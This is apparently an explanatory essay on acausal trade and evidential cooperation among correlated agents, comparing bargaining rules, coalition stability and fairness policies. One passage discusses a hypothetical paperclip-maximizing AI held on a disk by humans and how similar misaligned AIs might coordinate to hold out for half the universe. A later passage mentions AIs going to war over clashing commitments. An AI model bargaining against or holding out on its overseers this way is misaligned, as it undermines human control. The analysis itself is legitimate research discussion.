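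If every owner makes simulations, each gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a thousandth of a unit from each of a million galaxies, or 1,000 units.

Each owner contributes her own galaxy once and receives the same million galaxies' worth as everyone else. Nobody has to decide how much of one product is a fair exchange for another, and no owner can hold out for a larger share of the result. Forethought contrasts this with a trade between two galaxy owners who have linear values and want different things. Even if they could fill both galaxies in a way that was almost ideal for both, each would only about double what she had.

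In an ordinary society, every owner would rather keep her simulations while the others give up theirs, so Forethought expects taxation to be the most reliable solution. Correlated agents aren't tempted in this way, because an owner who keeps her simulations has evidence that the others are keeping theirs.

Switching can be worthwhile even when the owners' choices are only weakly correlated. Suppose the owners can't communicate, and one owner's switching raises each other owner's probability of switching by c. She gives up 1 unit by switching. In return, she gets a thousandth of a unit from her own galaxy and an expected 1,000 × c units from the other owners. She breaks even when c is about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Forethought remarks that even a 1% correlation could matter a lot across huge numbers of agents. In this example, she would gain about ten times what she gives up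 with a 1% correlation.

That calculation assumes that nobody else cares about simulations of her. In a very large universe, she has exact copies who do, and if she switches, they probably switch too. Forethought's test divides the number of correlated agents who share her consensus values by the number who share her personal ones, ideally weighting each agent by the strength of the correlation. She should switch if the ratio is above 1,000. If one agent in a million is a perfectly correlated copy, she needs a correlation of about 0.1 percentage points with everyone else for switching to be worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is, she needs about 10 percentage points. Her copies play the same role as the other clippers do for Alice.

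Even when the owners don't need to set a price, they have to agree on which shared good to fund. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as the good that everyone wants. She would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people from anywhere. Some people may also spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, however cheap those goods become, so coordination would not lead them to spend more. And if two groups have no values in common, as with clippers and staplers, there is no shared good to fund and they have to agree on a price.

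### Are agents with different values correlated enough?

Finnveden's figures of 10 and 20 points are illustrations, not estimates. If the groups are equal and the correlation within each group stays at 20 points, the range of acceptable deals changes as follows.

| Correlation across groups | Paperclips clippers need for each one given up | Most that staplers will make | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
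| 20 points | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 points | 1.33 | 4.50 | 3.38 |
| 10 points | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 points | 2.22 | 2.70 | 1.22 |
| 8 points | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| 5 points | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.38 |

The deal disappears at about 8.2 percentage points, which is 0.2 divided by the square root of 6. An agent's correlation with the other group has to be at least 41% of its correlation with its own group.

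DiGiovanni finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, which would make this test hard to pass. For clippers and staplers to trade, the product of the leverages must exceed 100 if that correlation is ten times as strong, and 10,000 if it is a hundred times as strong.

Buhler gives one argument for this in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, and credits DiGiovanni with a better version of it. Both rejecting causal decision theory is not enough to make two agents correlated. They must also process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about their connection, and have seen compatible evidence. Buhler thinks agents who meet all these conditions usually do so because of a shared origin, such as the same genes, experiences or architecture, which also shapes what they value. He compares this with biology, where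 two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features.

He supports this with a comparison. Alice has just eaten lunch and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Almost anyone would say she is more likely to be correlated with herself before lunch than with a randomly chosen agent elsewhere who also believes in superrational cooperation but has no common origin with her.

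Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile. Alice may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of her on different days may not be correlated. This fragility is a serious problem for a trade between two individuals, but less so for large groups, because it weakens correlations among clippers as well as between clippers and staplers, and only the ratio between the two matters. If every correlation in Finnveden's example were a hundred times weaker, the product would still be 1.5, provided each group was large enough for Alice's own sacrifice to remain negligible.

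The argument from shared origin affects the ratio, but the lunch comparison may exaggerate how much, because the earlier Alice is nearly a copy of the present one. Finnveden's condition uses Alice's average correlation with everyone who shares her values, and if many different kinds of mind arrive at those values, most of the agents who hold them have no common origin with her. Suppose one clipper in 100 is a near-copy with a correlation of 90 points, and Alice has a correlation of 10 points with everyone else, clipper or stapler. Her average correlation with clippers is then 10.8 points, barely higher than with staplers, and if staplers are in the same position, the product is above 5. But if her correlation with unrelated agents is only a tenth of a point, her average with clippers is about 1 point, ten times her correlation with staplers, and the trade fails. The result therefore depends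 heavily on how much correlation remains between agents with no common origin.

Finnveden thinks much could remain, because his procedure doesn't depend on any one agent's goals. But Buhler's conditions also apply to the choice to follow the procedure. A stapler with a very different mind may understand the procedure perfectly, yet its reasoning about whether to follow it may have little to do with Alice's. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are correlated, and so about how large the gains from shared goods would be.

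Another reply, which Buhler raises in a footnote, is that the gains might be large even if very few of the correlated agents have different values, because the total number of agents may be enormous or infinite. A larger population doesn't help clippers and staplers, because it contains more staplers who might help but also more clippers who give something up, so the product stays the same. It does help when returns diminish, because a small trade is then worthwhile even at a low relative correlation. The gain adds up across many agents, though it remains a small percentage of what each type would have had anyway.

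There may also be no correct figure for Alice and Bob to find. Alice will either cooperate or refuse, so nothing she observes could test her belief about what Bob would have done if she had chosen differently. Agents who reason badly about physics or mathematics eventually make predictions that fail, which gives them a reason to change their methods. They get far fewer such reasons to change how they judge choices that nobody makes. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact that either can check and still hold different beliefs about how strongly they are correlated.

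In the paperclip example, a disagreement like this can easily prevent a deal, even when neither group has made an error that the other could point to. Suppose clippers think their correlation with staplers is half their correlation with each other, while staplers think their correlation with clippers is 0.3 times their correlation with each other. Clippers then need 2 paperclips for each one they give up, but staplers will make at most 1.8.

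The reply is that agents probably judge such conditionals with the same methods they use for predictions they can test. If efficient reasoners everywhere develop similar methods, they should also estimate similar correlations. That would settle the disagreement between clippers and staplers, but the figure they agreed on could still be below 41%.

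## Dividing the gain by a bargaining rule

Alice and Bob can know the range of acceptable prices without knowing which price to use. They can't exchange offers, so each has to choose a price alone, and the trade may go wrong if their prices differ.

If Alice and Bob choose different splits, the harm depends on how their decisions are connected. Suppose Bob can pay $1 to give Alice $1,000,000, and she can send him any sum in return. If Bob predicts Alice's choice and helps only if she sends at least $300,000, sending $250,000 gets her nothing. In ECL nobody checks the amount, so a small mismatch just moves part of the gain from one agent to the other, but a larger one can cause a loss. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and her taking part makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to take part too. She then needs more than $2 back to gain on average, and if Bob settles on $1.90, she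 loses an average of 5 cents.

### A rule that the other side will also find

Alice needs a price that Bob is likely to choose as well. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it. A simple rule might be an obvious choice even if the price it leads to, such as $250,001, is not.

Treutlein argues that one agent's use of a rule is evidence that others use it too only if the rule is simple. He thinks agents are more likely to converge on a rule that follows from a few plausible axioms. He also prefers rules that economists have already published to newly invented ones, because other reasoners are more likely to arrive at the published ones. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology, unsupported by game-theoretic analysis.

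Alice can't gain by choosing whichever rule favours her. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL), Gloor (2018) warns against "superrationalizing", where the rule an agent thinks it follows differs from the one that guides its behaviour. Suppose Bob compares two reasonable rules and adopts the one that gives him more. His real rule is to adopt whichever rule gives him more, and if Alice reasons the same way, she adopts the other one because it gives her more.

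Agents that agree on a rule can still miss the outcome it requires if more than one combination of actions would produce it. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can each divide 1 unit of value between them in any way, including taking 2 for themselves at a cost of 1 to the other. The rule requires each to end up with 1 unit. This happens if both divide evenly, but also if each gives the other 2 and loses 1 itself. If one divides evenly while the other takes 2 for itself, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. Treutlein thinks such ties would be rare, and that the even division would be the natural choice.

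### Three rules for Bob's transfer

The usual bargaining rules all start from a disagreement point and divide the gains above it. Here that point is the outcome without a trade, although the mathematician John Nash later proposed deriving it from the threats each side could make.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains. In the small trade, if Bob sends t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t. The product is zero at $2 and $2.50 and highest halfway between, at $2.25.

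Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal that the other would accept. The most Alice could gain is 25 cents, if Bob sends $2.50, and the most Bob could gain is 50 cents, if he sends $2. Their solution has Bob send $2.25, which gives each of them half of their maximum gain.

The equal-gains rule, which Finnveden finds natural for this trade, sets 0.5t − 1 equal to 2.5 − t.

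| Rule | Bob sends | Alice expects to gain | Bob expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $2.25 | 12.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $2.25 | 12.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Equal gains | $2.33 | 16.7 cents | 16.7 cents |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky prices are the same here because each extra cent Bob sends costs him a fixed amount and benefits Alice by a fixed amount. They differ if Bob has only $2.30 to send. The Nash price stays at $2.25, which he can still afford, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky price falls to about $2.19 because the most Alice could gain has dropped to 15 cents.

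This difference comes from the axioms. Both solutions leave no gain unclaimed, treat the agents alike and ignore the units in which each agent's utility is measured. Nash also required that removing options other than the agreed one should not change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that an agent whose best possible outcome improves should not end up with less, other things being equal.

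Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the more likely Schelling point. Its axioms are simpler when there are many parties, and it also has support from a standard model of haggling. In that model, two sides take turns making offers, with a small chance after each round that talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. He notes that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for its rival, but concedes that this may be because it came first and is named after someone more famous. He only hopes that results about haggling carry over to agents who never exchange offers.

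He also objects that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives a goal no extra weight when more agents share it. Suppose two agents share one goal, a third has another, and cooperation creates 1 unit of value to divide between the goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two-thirds, because the product it maximizes includes that goal's gain twice, once for each agent who holds it.

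A different weakness of the equal-gains rule is that it needs a common unit. Treutlein accepts equal splits where both sides value the same currency, but ECL has to work for arbitrary values. In the trade where Bob makes 10 paperclips and asks for between 20 and 30 staples, the Nash price is 25 staples. Nothing about Alice or Bob determines how to compare a paperclip with a staple, but the equal-gains price depends on that comparison. It is 22.5 staples if one paperclip counts the same as one staple, and 29.7 if one paperclip counts the same as 100 staples.

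### The price rises with the payer's benefit

None of these rules keeps the price near the counterparty's cost. Suppose Bob pays L to give Alice a benefit of G, her correlation is cA and his is cB. His minimum is L / cB and her maximum is cA × G. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions the price is halfway between them:

price = ½ × (L / cB + cA × G)

and under the equal-gains rule it is

price = (L + cA × G) / (1 + cB).

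With correlations of 50 points, each extra dollar of benefit to Alice raises the Nash price by 25 cents and the equal-gains price by 33 cents, no matter how little Bob spends. Bob's cost is $1 throughout the table.

| Benefit to Alice | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, 50 points | Equal gains, 50 points | All three rules, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.50 | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| $1,000 | $251 | $334 | $500.50 |
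| $1,000,000 | $250,001 | $333,334 | $500,000.50 |

With perfect correlation, Bob receives about half a million dollars for an act that costs him one dollar. If he found a way to help at no cost, he would receive at most one dollar less.

A limit on what Alice can pay reduces the price, but she can still end up sending everything she has. If she has only $10,000 to send and the correlations are 50 points, the product of the gains is still rising when her money runs out, so the Nash solution is for her to send all of it.

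The price is also lower if Bob's returns to money diminish quickly. Suppose the correlation is perfect, he owns $10, and each doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him. The Nash price for the million-dollar benefit then falls from $500,000 to about $98,000, which is still about 98,000 times his cost. He gets less because the first few thousand dollars give him most of what he could gain, so he has less reason to hold out for more.

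### Adding up everyone's utilities

Oesterheld starts with the total gain rather than how to divide it. He argues that to get the full gains from trade, participants should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

A case that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong shows why the sum has to be the same for everyone. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either goal. Every unit spent on Alice's goal gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's returns diminish, and x units spent on his goal in one place give him √(2x) units of utility. Without trade, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets about 3.16.

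Now suppose Alice gives Bob's utility the same weight as her own, while Bob gives his own utility three times the weight of hers. She spends half a unit on Bob's goal and he spends 4.5 units on it. Alice ends up with 10, as before, and Bob with 4. If each had spent 2.5 units on Bob's goal, she would still have 10 and he would have 4.47. Treutlein proves that, under fairly general conditions, agents who use different weights always leave some gain unclaimed in this way.

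The Nash solution in this case is for each to spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. They would reach the same outcome if both maximised Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's. So a bargaining rule and a weighted sum needn't conflict, and the dispute is over where the weights come from.

One of Oesterheld's suggestions is variance normalisation, which rescales the agents' utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes, and then adds them up. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed in 2020 that this gives everyone equal influence over the result, assuming we know little about what people want.

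Treutlein objects that maximising the sum of normalised utilities can leave an agent worse off than it would be without trade. In his example, one agent can give up 1 unit of its own utility to raise the other's by 3. The other can do nothing in return, because the act it prefers for itself is already the best one for its partner. The two utility functions have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative weight, and the sum is highest when the first agent gives up its 1 unit and gets nothing back. Treutlein thinks that a rational agent would decline, and that the others should therefore not expect it to take part.

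The method also fails for Bob's transfer, because it doesn't produce a price. With equal weights on each side's dollars, the total is $4 whether Bob sends $2.01 or $2.49. If Alice's dollars have even slightly more weight than his, the total is highest when he sends her everything he owns.

A defender could reply that agents should commit to the sum before they know whether they will gain or lose by it. Gloor gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. Before either knows who will be hungrier, both do better by agreeing that the hungrier one will get more, even though the other will later wish for an even split. Treutlein answers that agents always have some beliefs about how they will fare, and that the trade has to look good given those beliefs. Gloor is sceptical too, since even a small asymmetry can break the connection between the agents. If Alice commits because she suspects she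 will be on the winning side, her commitment is no evidence that agents without this suspicion commit as well.

Gloor's ideal procedure keeps the shared sum but chooses the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to their power. This prevents anyone from losing, but the agents have to decide how to divide the gains before they can calculate the weights, so using the sum no longer avoids the bargaining problem.

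### Agents with very intense preferences

Suppose Alice's utility function assigns every dollar 1,000 times as much utility as Bob's does, and Bob knows this. If the agents maximized the sum of their raw utilities, Bob should send Alice everything he has. An agent would then do best if others believed its utilities were enormous.

Variance normalisation removes this advantage by scaling her numbers back down. The Nash price also stays at $2.25, because multiplying her gain by 1,000 multiplies the product by 1,000 at every price, so the same price still maximises it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky price doesn't change either, since it depends only on the fraction of its maximum gain that each side gets. Under the equal-gains rule, her intensity lowers the price to about $2.001, because even a tiny payment above her minimum counts as a large gain, so she would have been better off seeming indifferent.

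It makes sense to ignore the scale because a utility function represents how an agent ranks outcomes and gambles, and multiplying every number in it by 1,000 leaves those rankings unchanged. The agent would make the same choices with either set of numbers, so Bob could not work out which set is correct by predicting its behaviour.

Intensity does matter when it affects how much an agent would give up. If Alice would part with $500,000 for Bob's help, she pays more under all three rules than if she would part with only $50. Bob also gets more if helping costs him more. With correlations of 50 points, each extra dollar of cost adds a dollar to the Nash price. Agents who can't communicate can't exaggerate these figures, but each still depends on the other's estimate of them.

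### Groups that could leave

A bargaining rule assumes that either everyone joins the deal or nobody trades. With three or more parties, some of them might do better by making their own deal. The core is the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off by leaving. It limits what any one agent can demand, because the others have a reason to trade without an agent that demands too much.

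With only two agents, the core includes every price from the floor to the ceiling, because the only group that could leave is one agent alone. A rival supplier can narrow that range. Suppose Carol can also give Alice the $1,000,000 at a cost of $1, Alice needs only one supplier, and all deals are completely reliable. If the plan pays Bob $250,000, Alice and Carol can leave him out and agree on $100,000. Bob and Alice could then agree on less, and so on until the price reaches $1, the only stable price. This result depends on Bob and Carol acting independently. If they think alike, Carol's decision to undercut Bob is evidence that he undercuts her, and both may do better by keeping the price up.

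The Nash solution doesn't always lie in the core. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents each have 3 units of utility without trade. Two of them can do a lot for everyone, while the third can do very little for the others. The Nash solution gives the two productive agents 4.33 each and the third agent 5.67, so the one who contributes least gains most. But the productive pair could get 5 each by trading only with each other. One stable outcome gives them 5 each and leaves the third agent with 3.

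When a deal between two agents harms a third, as can happen in Finnveden's three-player game, it is unclear what the third agent can ask for. In the game, Alice can press a button that takes $1 each from her and Carol and gives Bob $3. Bob's button takes $1 each from him and Carol and gives Alice $3. Carol's button takes $1 from her and gives Alice and Bob $1 each. All three can also send each other money.

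| Who presses | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice and Bob | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Alice and Bob can get $2 each without Carol, so they won't accept less. Carol would have $0 if nobody cooperated. Satisfying all three would take $4, but the most they can create is $3. Finnveden's cooperative procedure requires everyone to do better than with no cooperation, but he thinks it more likely that Alice and Bob would cooperate with each other and leave Carol with the loss.

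Carol might still take part if she accepts that Alice and Bob will press their buttons whatever she does. She could then press hers, hoping they compensate her, and finish at, say, −$1.50 instead of −$2, with Alice and Bob on $2.25 each. She would have to believe that her helping is evidence that they will compensate her, but that her refusing is no evidence that they will stop pressing their buttons. Finnveden isn't sure that she could reasonably believe this, and doesn't know how to build it into a general procedure.

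Treutlein has a similar example in which a deal would benefit everyone but is unstable. If all three agents pursue their own goals, they get 5, 5 and 15 units. A compromise would give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two also share a goal, and by pursuing it together they get 8 each and leave the third with 5. No outcome gives the pair 8 each while the third keeps its 15. Suppose the agents expect that anyone left out of a deal will keep pursuing its own goal, and that nobody will make a separate deal at its expense. Then the core is empty.

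He takes this as a strong argument against using the outcome without trade as the disagreement point. He also proves that the core is never empty under two conditions. Each agent's utility must be a sum of what the different agents contribute, and a group that leaves must expect outsiders to behave in the way that is worst for it but still efficient for some group they could form. The efficiency requirement excludes outright threats. He suggests using the same expectation to set each agent's disagreement point, as the best it could do alone if everyone else made the deals that were worst for it. In the example, this lowers the third agent's disagreement point from 15, which it would get if nobody traded, to 5, and leaves the other two at 5. The third agent can then no longer insist on keeping 15.

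### Why equilibrium doesn't fix the price

Economists often narrow down the possible outcomes of a game to its Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own act. (Nash equilibrium is a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution.) For agents in separate universes whose utility is a sum of everyone's contributions, the only Nash equilibrium is essentially for all of them to pursue their own values. Dependency equilibria, which take account of what each act implies about the others' acts, allow cooperation, but under Treutlein's theorem they also allow any terms of trade that leave both sides at least as well off as no trade.

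A price of $400,000, for example, is an equilibrium if Alice believes that Bob will help for exactly that sum and do nothing for any other, while Bob believes that she will pay it if he helps and send nothing if he doesn't. Alice never sends $399,999, so nothing that happens can contradict her belief that Bob would do nothing in that case. The formal definition gives every possible act a small probability, works out what each would imply, and then lets the probabilities of the unused acts shrink to zero. Whoever constructs the equilibrium is free to choose what those acts imply. If Alice instead believed that Bob would be just as likely to help if she sent a dollar less, she would send less, and $400,000 would no longer be an equilibrium.

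Even simple games can have too many equilibria to choose from. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that, in a two-player game where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium in that game.

The concept excludes some cooperation. In another of Treutlein's examples, every agent is equally likely to be either of two types. Each agent can produce 2 units for every agent of either type, or 3 units for every agent of its own type and none for the other. With two agents, even if their choices match perfectly, cooperating is worth 4 units to each and acting selfishly is worth 4.5, so cooperation can't be an equilibrium. With ten other agents instead of one, cooperating is worth 22 units and acting selfishly is worth 18, so cooperation can be an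 equilibrium.

Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium too, but so are the outcomes at $2.02 and $333,334, so this result doesn't favor a price of $250,001. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how their acts are connected. He considers this too strong for agents who have no means, such as repeated dealings or simulations of each other, of arriving at common beliefs. Without common beliefs, Alice and Bob might act on different prices, each reasonably given their own beliefs. Someone who wants Bob to accept $2.02 therefore needs a reason for Alice to think that Bob would help at that price, and the fact that $2.02 is an equilibrium doesn't provide one.

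## Arguments for holding a demand near the counterparty's cost

Competition could give Alice that reason. If someone else would do the same job for $3, Bob can hardly expect her to pay him $250,001.

### When several agents can supply the same thing

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and needs only one unit. One seller can make it at a cost of 1 and another at a cost of 2. If the first seller had no rival, any price between 1 and 10 would benefit both sides. With a rival, the two sellers undercut each other, as Bob and Carol did, until the price reaches 2, below which the second seller would lose by selling. The first seller then makes the sale at a price between 1 and 2. The price will be just under 2 if the sellers name their prices, and may be close to 1 if the buyer can make a final offer. The buyer keeps at least 8 of the total gain of 9.

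The rival's cost sets this limit. If the rival's cost were 8, the first seller could charge almost 8 for something that costs him 1. Competition therefore keeps a price near the seller's cost only when the next-best supplier's cost is nearly as low.

Agents with no contact can't openly bid against each other, so the buyer has to work out what each seller would accept. Weak correlations reduce the competition between sellers. If every correlation between the buyer and a seller is 50 points, the first seller needs at least 2, the second needs at least 4, and the buyer will pay at most 5, so the price is between 2 and 4. At 40 points, the sellers need at least 2.5 and 5, but the buyer will pay at most 4. The second seller can no longer trade, so the first can charge anything up to 4.

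Only rivals with different goals can put pressure on Bob to lower his price. If Carol also wants staples to exist, wherever they are, then the staples Alice makes in return for Carol's help are as good for Bob as staples he earned himself. Neither Bob nor Carol gains by undercutting the other, because a lower price means fewer staples.

Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, makes the argument from competition twice when he discusses trades with an AI that wants only paperclips. In one case, humans have the AI suspended on a disk. Soares assumes for the sake of argument that they can check what any code it writes would do. They will keep it there unless it writes a new AI that uses 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humanity would want on reflection. Soares says they needn't offer it half the universe, because if it refuses the 0.1%, they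 can store it and try a different AI.

In the other case, the humans are the sellers. They decide whether to release the AI and want half the universe in return. If other teams are close behind with similar designs, the next misaligned AI can ask for less than the humans do, and the first AI may trade with that one instead.

Bob and Carol could keep the price up if they thought alike, but how alike sellers must be depends on how their decisions are connected. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 and ask for 9. The buyer picks one at random, so each expects to gain 4. If only one drops to 8.90, that seller gains 7.90. If both drop, each expects to gain 3.95. A seller who is certain that the other will do whatever he does should stay at 9. But if there is a 2% chance that the other's decision is unrelated to his, he does better by dropping. A smaller cut would be worthwhile at an even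 smaller chance, so similarity alone can keep a price up only among near-copies.

Sellers who can read each other's code could keep their prices at 9 even if they are less similar. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, but never cooperate with one that defects. If their result carries over to prices, a seller could adopt a policy of staying at 9 only when it can prove that its rival will too. Undercutting would then gain nothing, because the rival would foresee it and lower its price as well.

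This is a problem for Soares's first case, since AIs similar enough to replace one another may also refuse for the same reasons. Suppose there are 100 candidates with different goals, and that if all of them hold out, the humans eventually give half the universe to one chosen at random. Each candidate then expects 0.5% if they all hold out, while the first can get 0.1% immediately by accepting. If it values resources linearly, it should refuse when the probability that all the others refuse, given that it does, is above 20%. But if the humans would rather leave every candidate on the disk than give in, the AIs get nothing by holding out.

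Competition can also raise a price. If one seller has a cost of 1 and two buyers value the good at 10 and 9, the price ends between 9 and 10. A universe large enough to contain many Bobs probably contains many agents who want what Bob makes. Before Alice relies on competition, she needs some reason to think sellers outnumber buyers.

### Refusing an unfair split

A buyer with no other supplier can still refuse. Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes two agents who know each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent proposes to defect in one round while the other always cooperates, which would give the proposer 14 and the other agent 9.

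Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should refuse 9, even though 9 is better than 8, because agents who can read its code will never offer it 12 if it would accept 9. His rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If 12 each is fair, the agent can accept 10 when the other side gets 11, but should turn down 11 when the other side gets 13, even though 11 is more than 10.

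Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (last edited in 2016) describes a probabilistic version of this policy. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair, she accepts any offer of $5 or more. If the proposer demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then expects just under $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than half. She expects about $3.33, whereas she would get nothing if she refused every unequal split. Refusing them all would also prevent a deal between two agents whose ideas of a fair share differed by a cent.

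People in experiments refuse more readily than this. In one set of results that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. On average, a proposer would therefore earn $4.80 by offering $5, $3.15 by offering $3 and $1.80 by offering $1. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing low offers this often may make sense when some responders are more lenient. If most responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, a proposer who offers them $3 earns $4.90 on average. But if more than 1 in 14 responders instead accept such offers 90% of the time, offering $3 becomes better than offering $5.

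The same policy works for a price. The buyer accepts with a probability just below

(fair price − seller's cost) / (price demanded − seller's cost).

In an example on the same page, a used car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. If both consider $6,500 fair and the seller asks for $7,400, the buyer should accept just under 62.5% of the time, which is the seller's gain at the fair price divided by his gain at the asking price ($1,500/$2,400).

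This formula shows why refusing doesn't bring the price down to cost. Suppose Bob's help costs him $1 and is worth $10 to Alice, each can reliably predict the other, and Bob sincerely thinks $5.50, which splits the gain equally, is fair. The table gives the upper limits for Alice if Bob keeps asking for $5.50.

| Price Alice thinks fair | How often she accepts $5.50 | What she expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
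| $5.50 | 100% | $4.50 |
| $4.00 | 67% | $3.00 |
| $2.00 | 22% | $1.00 |
| $1.10 | 2% | $0.10 |

The closer the price a buyer considers fair is to the seller's cost, the more often she has to refuse and the less she gains. If she thinks he should get exactly his cost, she has to refuse every price above it.

She would do better if Bob gave way, but he can follow the same policy. If she insists on paying $1.10, she would gain $8.90 instead of the $4.50 he thinks fair, so he agrees just over half the time, and she expects slightly less than $4.50. As Yudkowsky intends, neither side can gain by adopting a more favourable idea of fairness. Refusal therefore supports a price near cost only if there is already a good reason to call that price fair, but the usual bargaining rules put the fair price about halfway between Bob's cost and the most she would pay.

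The policy also has to affect what the other side does. Yudkowsky adds in the 2013 post that a seller loses nothing when a buyer turns him down if he can go next door and find another buyer with the same policy. On the *Ultimatum Game* page, a responder who follows evidential decision theory accepts $1 once she has seen the offer, because refusing is no longer evidence that the offer will be better. To refuse, she would need to be updateless, which means keeping to the policy she would have chosen before learning anything about her situation. In ECL, she never sees Bob's price, so she can refuse only the price she expects him to choose.

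### Disagreements about what is fair

Yudkowsky designed the policy for agents who honestly disagree about what is fair, but they still lose value by disagreeing. In the discussion of his 2013 post, one commenter proposed giving each agent what the other thinks is its fair share. If one agent thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. Another commenter objected that an agent would then lose nothing by making the other's share smaller. Yudkowsky's rule requires an agent to lose something whenever it claims more, so the two would have to give up more than under the first commenter's proposal.

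*Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment of the idea, shows how large the loss can be. In its example, two players would each get 1 by always cooperating, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will let the other have at most 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, which is less than the 0.8 that its opponent thought it should get.

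Fixed commitments can be worse. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who care only about the consequences of their choices and so adapt to whatever others have already committed to. Each wants to commit first, before it has thought much about what the other might do. Two AIs might both resolve to punish bullies, but go to war when they meet years later because one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier trade where Bob has only $2.30 to send, the Nash solution sets the price at $2.25 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets it at about $2.19. If Alice has committed to accepting no less than the Nash price and Bob to paying no more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky price, they can't trade, even though the two prices differ by only about six cents.

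The post suggests that acausal bargaining intensifies the race. When many others may be predicting its thoughts, an agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

One reply is that capable agents would anticipate this and settle on the same idea of fairness. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), finds no strong reason to expect this. He accepts that conditional commitments can stop agents from overlooking obvious possibilities. But each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's, since an agent known to adjust its demand gives the other a reason to ask for more. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) found a similar difficulty with learning agents. Agents that couldn't adapt to a different norm had trouble reaching agreement.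 A willingness to adapt helped, but it created a trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

Agents might instead agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), agents use programs that first make their usual demands and then renegotiate if these conflict. Under certain assumptions, this guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. The guarantee is valuable when the alternative is a war that leaves both agents worse off than surrender, but it doesn't help Alice in an ordinary trade, because the efficient outcome that is worst for her gives Bob the entire gain and leaves her no better off than having no deal.

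These are reasons for both sides to avoid extreme demands. If Alice commits to paying only $2.02 for help worth $1,000,000 to her, she risks losing nearly all of that value to save part of the price.

### Pricing without knowing one's side

The remaining argument is that Alice should choose a policy for both roles, as if she might turn out to be either the buyer or the seller. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* applies this idea to two players dividing $100. A proposer might want to commit to offering one cent, and a responder might want to commit to refusing anything below $99.99. But if the players reason alike, both will make these commitments, the responder will refuse the offer, and neither will get anything. The post recommends committing to offer $50 as proposer and to refuse less than $50 as responder.

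That argument leads to an equal split. It leads to a price near cost only if we also assume that the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that, under this uncertainty, a higher demand earns more if the buyer accepts it but is more likely to be refused.

In an illustrative case, the seller's cost is 1 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller knows these odds but not the actual value. He names one price, the buyer accepts if she values the good at more than that, and both keep their word. At a price of P, the seller's average gain is (P − 1)(100 − P)/100 and the buyer's is (100 − P)²/200.

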